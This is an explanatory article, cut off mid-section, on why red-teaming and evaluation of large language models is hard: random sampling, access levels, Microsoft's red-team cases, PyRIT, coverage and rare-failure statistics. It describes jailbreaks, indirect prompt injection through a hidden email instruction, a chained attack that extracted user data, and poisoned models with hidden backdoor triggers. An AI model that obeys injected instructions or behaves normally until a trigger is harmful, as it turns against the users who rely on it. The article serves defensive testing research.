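# Security testing of large AI models: why scale and open access make flaws and attacks hard to find

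## What is tested, who has access and what counts as an attack

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of numerical settings (called parameters, or weights) acquired in training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Security testing means looking for ways an outsider could make a model do harm, reveal private information or follow the wrong person's instructions. Developers do much of this before release, and afterwards they monitor live use for attacks that the tests did not cover. The best-known method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find flaws before real attackers do.

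Red-teaming is older than language models, and much of ordinary computer security applies to them. The main difference is that a model's output is partly random.

### How a model produces an answer

A model receives its input as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. In the usual formula, a token *i* with score $z_i$ gets the probability

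$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads them out. Since every draw changes the text on which the next draw depends, one early token ("Sure" where "Sorry" was almost as likely) can settle whether the whole answer is a refusal.

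A prompt therefore has a range of possible answers, some more likely than others. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed input produces a given harmful output when the model is sampled once. If it is 2%, a tester who tries the prompt once has a 98% chance of seeing a safe answer and may well record a pass. Someone who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting the harmful output at least once.

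Even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the top-scoring token, a model on a shared server usually still gives varying answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Testers can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one scores higher.

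Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Each model got each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, the figure was 5% to 12%, though some of that variation came from the judge rather than the model under test. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm, which suggests that models respond inconsistently mainly where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

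A model that refuses a clearly harmful request once may still answer it when asked many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 313 harmful requests from a standard set, with no trick wording, and sampled each one 10,000 times. On a single try at temperature 0, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%, a difference the single try did not reveal. Both models are small by current standards, and the percentages may not carry over to the largest ones. But large models sample their answers in the same way, so repeated requests can draw rare harmful answers from them too.

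### Why a flaw in a model is hard to patch

A programmer who receives a report of a fault in ordinary software will normally try to reproduce it, find the lines responsible, change them, and add a test that fails if the fault returns. Intermittent faults are the exception. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of Microsoft's red team, describes conventional security flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. A prompt that draws harmful content from a model often lacks all three properties. The tester may not know how often the prompt will work, why it worked, or which other prompts would work for the same reason. People may also disagree on whether the answer was harmful.

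Repair is also imprecise, because no line in the weights corresponds to the bad answer. The developer can train the model on more examples of refusal or add a classifier, which here means a second model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Either step may block the reported wording but not a similar one, and either may make the system refuse innocent requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and they do not expect the rounds to end.

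### Three meanings of scale

When people say that scale makes testing harder, they may mean the size of the model, the volume of use or the breadth of the attack surface.

A model's size is its number of parameters. Larger models tend to know more and follow instructions better, and attackers can exploit both. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may act on a malicious instruction written in an encoding that a small model cannot read. Testers of larger models therefore have to cover attacks that would fail on smaller ones.

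Volume is the amount of use. People and programs query language models billions of times every day, according to Angell and colleagues. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would occur about a thousand times a day, but a test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss it. High volume also makes attacks harder to find, because attackers' queries are mixed in with far more harmless ones.

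Breadth is the extent of the attack surface, which is every place where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. Typed English is one such place, and other languages, images, voice, uploaded files, web pages and connected tools add more. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of the messages that individual account holders send to ChatGPT. A product with 50 languages, three kinds of input and 20 tools has 3,000 combinations of language, input and tool, before counting the different attacks that could be tried on each.

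A model can rank high on size, volume of use or breadth of attack surface without ranking high on the other two. A small model inside a popular phone app may have enormous volume and a narrow attack surface, while a laboratory's largest model has hardly any users in the weeks before release.

### Levels of access

How much an attacker can do depends on how they access the model. Open access, or access for the general public, comes in several forms. Most people use an app. Businesses and programmers use a programming interface, which lets their own software send queries to the developer's servers. Some developers also offer hosted retraining, often called fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. That version stays on the developer's machines. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the model itself. The table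 describes the typical case, but individual products differ.

| Access | What an attacker can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Type, speak or upload files; use whatever tools the product includes | The account, the conversation and the tool calls, within its privacy rules | The model, the filters, the tools and the account's access |
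| Programming interface | Automate queries in large numbers; write the standing instructions; often set the temperature; build other products on the model | Inputs, outputs and the paying customer, but often not the person using the customer's product | The model, the filters, limits on the rate of queries, and the customer's access |
| Hosted retraining | All of the above, and train the model on chosen examples, which can weaken its refusals | The training examples as well as the later queries | Which examples it accepts; whether it tests, restricts or withdraws the retrained version |
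| Downloaded weights | Run the model without filters or limits; retrain it freely; study its internals to design attacks | Nothing, unless users publish or report what they do | Future releases only; copies already downloaded stay as they are |

Each row gives the attacker more access than the one above it. In the first three, the developer can still protect the model fairly well because it runs on the developer's machines. In the fourth, the developer loses that protection and can no longer monitor the model at all. Hosted retraining is perhaps the least obvious risk of the four. The customer never holds the weights but can change behaviour that the developer spent months testing, so the test results for the original model no longer apply to the version in use.

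The level of access also determines which attack methods are available. Some methods use the model's internals to calculate which change to an input will push the output toward what the attacker wants. These methods typically need full access, which most commercial systems do not provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that withholding full access offers limited protection, because simple hand-written prompts often work just as well.

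### Four kinds of attack

Many bad outputs don't count as attacks because nobody intended harm. Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as malicious ones, because ordinary users can come upon harmful content by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than a malicious user eliciting the same content. Sorting attacks by target is useful because the target largely determines who can notice them.

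**Getting forbidden help.** The attacker is the user, who wants something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as working malware. An input that gets it is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more valuable because other people can copy it and use it for their own requests. The user won't complain about the result, and the people it later harms may never learn that a model was involved, so only the developer, through its monitoring, has a good chance of noticing the attack when it happens.

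Indirect prompt injection turns a model against its user through instructions hidden in material the model reads. Many models now work as agents, which act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages, and they read material written by strangers during a task. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox. The email contains a hidden instruction that makes the assistant include a malicious link in the summary. The attack works because the user's instructions and the scammer's text reach the model in one stream of tokens, and models often fail to tell them apart. The user may notice the attack if the agent shows its steps. The developer may notice an odd sequence of tool calls, but has no suspicious account to look for because the account belongs to the victim.

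**Copying the model.** Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Developers do it routinely with their own models, to make cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when an outsider harvests answers in bulk against the owner's terms. Every single query can be an ordinary question, and other users lose nothing that they would feel. Only the developer can see the pattern, and only by comparing the number, timing and similarity of queries across accounts. (A thief could also break into the servers and take the weights, but that is a conventional burglary and calls for conventional defences.)

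**Corrupting the model before release.** Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the open web. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents there in the hope that they end up in the training text. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The people who gather and screen the training text have the first chance to catch the planted documents. Testers are unlikely to find the backdoor, because they don't know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it. After release, the developer might find it in live traffic if somebody uses the trigger and the result looks strange enough to investigate.

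### Benchmarks, red-teaming and live monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on several models and compare the results. But Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that it covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes much more human effort and its results are harder to compare, but a red team can follow up a surprise, attack the whole product and not just the model, and find kinds of harm that nobody has yet defined. These findings often become the next benchmark. A red team can prove that a flaw exists by finding it, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there are no flaws, and the strength of that evidence depends on the team's time, skill and level of access.

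Both methods commonly report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts under stated test conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates can be compared when they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. Studies differ in the requests they include, the model's settings, the judge that decides what counts as success, and how they combine repeated tries. For the earlier prompt with an elicitation probability of 2%, a team that samples once per trial will report a success rate of about 2%, while a team testing the same model that counts a success whenever any of 100 tries works will report about 87%. The paper likens this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares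 two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

An attack's success rate can vary even under identical conditions. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate from one session may not be repeated in the next, and they suggest using a series of runs to get a rough estimate.

Unlike these tests, live monitoring examines what real people send to a released system. Classifiers usually scan the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to human reviewers. Three figures describe how well this works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a detector flags. The miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all traffic that consists of attacks, which is easy to overlook because it depends on the users rather than the detector.

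Suppose a service handles a million exchanges and 100 of them are attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 90 of the attacks but also flag 9,999 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. Reviewers can identify the false alarms by reading the flagged exchanges, but the ten missed attacks raise no alarm. The developer therefore has to estimate the miss rate another way, typically by having a red team send known attacks and counting how many the detector misses.

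## Microsoft's tests of more than 100 AI products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In its early years the team mainly looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that older machine-learning systems would misclassify. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that between 2021 and October 2024 the team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. Some were standalone models hosted in the cloud, and the rest were applications built around a model, such as Microsoft's copilot assistants. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

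The team's work grew and also changed. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Microsoft began connecting language models to databases, tools and other software, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. Later models accepted images and audio, and some could act on the user's behalf. These additions created more ways to attack the systems, and tools also increased the harm an attack could do, because an agent can send a bad email as well as write it. In 2021 the team worked mainly on the security of applications, but it has since devoted a growing share of its operations to harmful content, such as hate speech and material about self-harm.

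### How the team chooses what to attack

The team starts with the damage an attacker could cause and works back to how they might cause it. It considers what a system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help with short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a flaw would matter far more.

Testers can also use a model's abilities to decide which tests to skip. A small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need to be tested for dangerous advice about them. Testers can skip fewer tests with larger models. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, for example, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

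Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of a whole product in which the testers chained three weaknesses. They used prompts in a less common language to reveal some of the system's internal functions, then used a hidden instruction to make the system write a program that used those functions. Running the program extracted private user data. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand. Someone who had tested each step separately might have recorded three minor faults.

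The red team finds flaws, and the product teams have to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that no fix is complete, because if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model produce it. They think the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains, through repeated repairs, safer system design and laws that deter attackers. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory error that caused widespread problems in software in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated it, but better design now prevents most of the harm.

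### Two cases: an image input and a video component

In one published case, the team tested a model that accepts a picture and a typed message together. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they put the instructions in the picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues blame insufficient safety training. They give no success rates, so the size of the gap is unknown, but testing only typed requests would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

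The other case involved a flaw in an outdated version of a common video component, not in the model's behaviour. An application that used generative AI to process uploaded videos relied on this version. The flaw was of a well-known type: a specially made file could make the server fetch information from inside the company's network that the uploader had no right to see. The developers installed a secure version and cut the component off from the network.

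The video flaw was easier to fix because the developers knew which component was at fault and could check that the new version had removed the problem. But questioning the model would not have exposed the flaw, so the team still carries out conventional security tests.

### How the combinations multiply

A developer who wants to test 10 types of harm in 20 languages, through 3 kinds of input and with each of 15 tools, has 10 × 20 × 3 × 15 = 9,000 combinations to cover. Because a model's answers vary, one try of each is not enough, and 100 trials of each come to 900,000 tests. Even 100 trials would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries. One more tool adds 60,000 tests, and one more type of harm adds 90,000. The developer has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes and, as Srivastava and colleagues add, whenever the structure of the application changes.

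This count is too high if many combinations share the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, harm type, language, input and tool would each affect the model independently, and the developer could test the 48 settings one at a time, in 4,800 trials. There is some evidence of such overlap. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but the red team found that refusals carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

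All three languages have a great deal of written text for a model to learn from. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested languages with less. He gave Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English requests drew no unsafe answers, while the others drew 35 out of 375, or 9.3%. The test is rough because software translated the requests, another model judged the answers, and the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five translations, not independent trials. Still, each of the five languages produced between five and eight unsafe answers, so one badly translated language can't explain the gap.

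His figures also show that the effect of background text depended on the language. Outside English, 19% of the answers were unsafe when the request came with background text, against 4% when it did not. In English, both figures were zero. A developer who tested background text only in English, and tested other languages only without it, would have missed most of the problem.

Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of settings. With 20 languages and 15 tools, that takes at least 300 combinations, or 30,000 trials at 100 per combination. Testing every pair would expose a weakness that needs a particular language and a particular type of harm, but it could easily miss an attack like the three-step one, which depended on several conditions at once.

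Testers can also reduce their work by concentrating on the worst risks, since a tool that transfers money deserves more trials than one that reports the weather. Microsoft has little choice but to set such priorities. From July 2025 to June 2026, its staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, while its red team ran more than 100 operations a year. Even if some operations covered several products, most releases probably received lighter checks than a red-team operation. But setting priorities works better against accidents than against attackers, because attackers can look for whatever the testers skipped.

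The number of tests needed is therefore well above 4,800 and well below 900,000. A developer can't work it out in advance, because only testing shows which combinations share a weakness.

### What automated testing adds

To cope with the volume, Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft (2024) released it publicly with its source code in February 2024. A tester gives PyRIT a goal and a starting set of harmful prompts. PyRIT uses a language model to write more prompts, sends them to the system under test and scores each reply with a classifier or another language model. It can then write its next message based on the score and repeat the process until it reaches the goal. It also stores the exchanges for later study.

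In one exercise on a Copilot product, the team generated several thousand harmful prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. If that meant, as a rough illustration, 5,000 prompts in five hours instead of three weeks, 900,000 tests would take PyRIT 900 hours, or a little over five weeks, and would take people more than ten years. Running tests in parallel would shorten PyRIT's time further. Repeating tests quickly also lets testers estimate how often a failure occurs, whereas a person working by hand might see it once and move on.

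Microsoft has built the tool into a service that lets customers test their own models and agents (Microsoft, 2025). Attackers can also download the tool, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it can jailbreak a model automatically.

PyRIT is weaker at testing agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that it is good at long adversarial conversations, scoring and record-keeping. But PyRIT does not itself run an agent's tools, track the agent's state or check whether the surrounding system enforces the agent's permissions. For example, it might show that a model agrees to delete a file it has no right to touch, but not whether the file would be deleted. The Alliance also notes that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, so users must assemble their own.

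### What still needs people

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, AI models can judge whether an answer is harmful in simple cases such as hate speech, but they are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has called in specialists. Judging other answers requires an understanding of the situation. In one set of tests, team members held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. Psychologists and doctors are helping the team write guidelines for judging such replies. Testers also read a great deal of disturbing material, which can wear them down, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away when they need to.

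Even a small error rate produces many wrong labels when a machine judges every test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector in its automated system was 89% accurate. At that rate, 900,000 tests would produce 99,000 wrong labels. The errors may also be biased in one direction. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate measures what the judge counts as harmful, which can differ from what the developer's policy forbids. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, the company's researchers found significant problems of this kind in both common red-teaming measures and AI judges.

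Knowledge of a language or culture is also hard to automate. Translation can lose slang, local euphemisms, and religious or political references, and with them the meaning of an attack. Gaikwad argues that the list of harms is a deeper problem, because a program that searches the list more thoroughly won't discover that something is missing from it. He calls the resulting difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap". He compares this to bank security around 1990, when cryptographers had shown that the mathematics was sound but had not examined the faulty installation, programming errors and careless procedures that caused nearly all the fraud at cash machines.

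Inventing new attacks was also once a human task, but automated systems are getting better at it. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that Google's automated red-teaming system for its Gemini 4 models earns rewards for finding new ways to manipulate a model, not just new wordings. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that doesn't need a ready-made list of harms, because it examines an agent's tools and works out what damage they could do. That should turn up many technical harms that a benchmark omits. But a description of an email tool shows only that the agent can send messages, not that a harmless-looking phrase is a threat in one region's politics. For now, testers need people from outside more for recognising unfamiliar harms than for inventing new attacks.

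### Measuring coverage

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much of the attack surface a test reached. A program can score very well by finding one trick and repeating it. Researchers have therefore begun to report coverage, the share of a list of possibilities that the test reached, alongside the success rate.

In ASPIRE, each test combines a harmful consequence, a method of attack and a place where the attacker's text enters the system, such as a calendar. Each combination counts as one vulnerability, however many times the attack succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis compare two versions of the search. One concentrated on refining attacks that had already shown promise, and it succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The other kept trying new things and found 81, although it succeeded in only 40.0% of its tests.

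Damianakis and Psounis also explain why narrow tests make a model look safer than it is. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attack of class *c*. An attacker needs only one class that works, so the model's real robustness is its lowest score over all classes, *C*. A test that tries only some of them, *S*, finds the lowest score within that smaller set, and

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ \ge\ \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

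The two sides are equal only if the test includes the class of attack the model is weakest against. Even an attacker free to use any class may overlook that one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general-purpose automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one particular technique.

The researchers' own system, AutoPI, uses a published catalogue of 34 prompt-injection techniques, divided into 132 variants. For each scenario, it writes an attack for every variant and reworks those that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, it made more than 90% of the techniques work at least once, while none of the rival attackers passed 65%. This measure counts only techniques that succeed, so a low score can mean either that the attacker tried too few techniques or that the model resisted them. The measure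 is therefore useful mainly for comparing attackers on the same model.

The range of attacks that testers find also matters for repairs, because developers train models to resist those attacks. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, the attacks used for training clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

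A search that aims for variety can also find more flaws overall. Wei and colleagues required their system to cover six categories of threat and avoid near-copies of the same prompt. It found 47 confirmed flaws in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts using the same number of queries found 12. This result comes from one model of modest size and may not hold for others.

High coverage figures can still mislead. He and colleagues report that ASPIRE reached 98.4% of the tools and all of the environments in its tests, but that is far from covering every combination. In the example with 9,000 combinations, a tester could include every harm type, language, input and tool at least once with 20 well-chosen combinations, and then truthfully report 100% coverage of all four after trying only 0.2% of the combinations. He and colleagues guard against this by keeping a map that separates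 confirmed weaknesses, failed attempts and untried combinations. Such a map still cannot include harms that its makers have not thought of.

### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft has increasingly gone outside the company to find such harms. Over the year covered by its 2026 transparency report, it worked with ten firms that do general AI testing, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026 it announced a broader programme, the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The post argues that many of the gravest failures take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, and that no single company's team can have all of it. (Public competitions, in which anyone may attack a system, are another way to bring in outsiders.)

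One half of the programme funds research through gifts from Microsoft to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some are studying how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others how AI can help defenders. NYU (2026) reports a gift of $25,000, and Pistorius (2026) reports the same amount for the University of Washington. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000, which is very little for a company of Microsoft's size, and each gift would not pay for much testing. The gifts come without conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but means Microsoft can't direct the money towards the languages or types of harm that its own tests have neglected.

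Microsoft wants a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who will take part in tests that require languages, cultural background or technical knowledge its own staff lack. According to its 2026 transparency report, the company is still building this network.

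## Predicting rare failures from small tests

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then release it to people who send it billions. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect failures that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release. When a small test finds no failures, elementary statistics can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, and newer methods try to estimate rates too low for the test to show directly.

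### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each use of a model fails with probability *p*, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* uses all go well is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 520 prompts has a 5% chance of showing a failure, but a million uses will produce about 100 failures.

Testers can also use the formula to put an upper bound on *p* after a test with no failures. The usual bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, found by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, at least 95% of such tests would find a failure, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper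 bound on the rate.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/520, or 0.58%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce some 5,800 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 520 refusals aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million prompts, all refused.

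Larger tests follow the same rule. OpenAI had five of its models each answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Across one model's answers, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound does not say how strongly a clean result supports the claim that a model is safe. To measure that, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an unacceptable rate *p*. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

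$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

A ratio of 1 means the clean result was equally likely at either rate, so it is not evidence for either one. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds of the unacceptable rate to a tenth of what they were. With 520 clean prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same test lowers that chance to about 7%.

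A developer who wants a ratio of τ or lower can work out the size of the test in advance:

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]} \ \approx\ \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}$$

At a harm rate of 1%, with *r* at one half, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds, and 458 cut them tenfold. A different standard requires that a model with a 1% harm rate have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt, which takes 299 prompts. All three prompt counts grow roughly tenfold when the harm rate falls tenfold.

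| Clean prompts needed to | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of a false pass below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the bottom row applies under Kaur's rule.

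If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the 1.4-in-100,000 limit, because the rates are mostly unmeasured. If one does, even a 100,000-trial benchmark won't settle the matter, and developers need another kind of evidence.

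The paper defends the use of benchmarks for common harms against critics who think them nearly worthless. It also shows that a single failure can be reassuring. When testing whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would typically produce about five. But when testing whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible failure is strong evidence that it can, while a test without failures is almost no evidence that it can't.

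### When 520 prompts count for fewer

These calculations assume roughly independent trials and a fixed rule for deciding what counts as harm. Benchmarks often break the assumption of independence, because their authors write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its neighbours. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

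where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, the figure falls to 153. Kaur treats the correction as approximate, but grouping always makes a clean result weaker evidence than the prompt count suggests.

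Sampling several answers to each prompt raises a similar problem. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 test prompts and found that four prompts, about 1.2%, produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per answer is what matters to users, but readers can't calculate it because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were judged more harmful.

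A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures makes the counted event more common, so a test of ordinary size may be able to measure it. But if a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber a failure that occurs once in 100,000 by about 100 to 1. Attack detectors have the same problem when real attacks are rare.

### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

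The likelihood ratio applies to red-teaming as well as benchmarks. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a procedure breaks an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the procedure fails to break the model under test, the ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$.

Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is then one ninth as likely to fail on an unsafe model as on an acceptable one (0.1/0.9), so a failure takes even odds down to a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. A benchmark that has to separate harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide equally strong evidence. If the campaign would instead break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first kind of campaign. The strength of the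 evidence from a failed attack therefore depends on the attack's success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure $q_1$, a developer would have to run the same campaign against a model already known to be unsafe, and laboratories almost never publish such results. $q_0$ is even harder to measure, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. Developers may also be tempted to count too many trials. A hundred prompts from an expert who adjusts each one based on the last answer count as one trial.

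### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Recording each answer only as a pass or a failure loses information. Two prompts may both draw refusals when tested, even though one has a one-in-fifty chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use that difference to forecast failures in sets of prompts far larger than the test set.

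The first step is to measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A quick way is to choose one harmful sentence in advance and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in turn. This requires no sampling, but it ignores every other wording of the same harmful answer. Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones comes closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes much more computation.

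They then rank the prompts by elicitation probability and look only at the highest. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is roughly the level that one prompt in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that one in 1,000 reaches. Statisticians call such levels quantiles. The developer wants to know the level that one prompt in 100,000 reaches, but the test is too small to measure it directly.

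To extend the pattern, the method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score that spreads out the tiny values crowded near zero:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate floods worse than any on record, gives reason to expect that the logarithm of this share often falls along a nearly straight line at the top end:

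$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the level that one prompt in *n* reaches, they set the share to 1/*n*, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through a score of −2.0 at one prompt in 100 and −1.6 at one in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 0.7%. The line rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so it reaches −0.8 at one in 100,000, which is a probability of 11%. No prompt in the test had much more than a 0.7% chance of drawing the harmful answer, but the forecast is that someone who sends 100,000 similar prompts will probably find one that works about 11% of the time.

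### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 prompts for each topic using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had trained to help without refusing. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with log-normal forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

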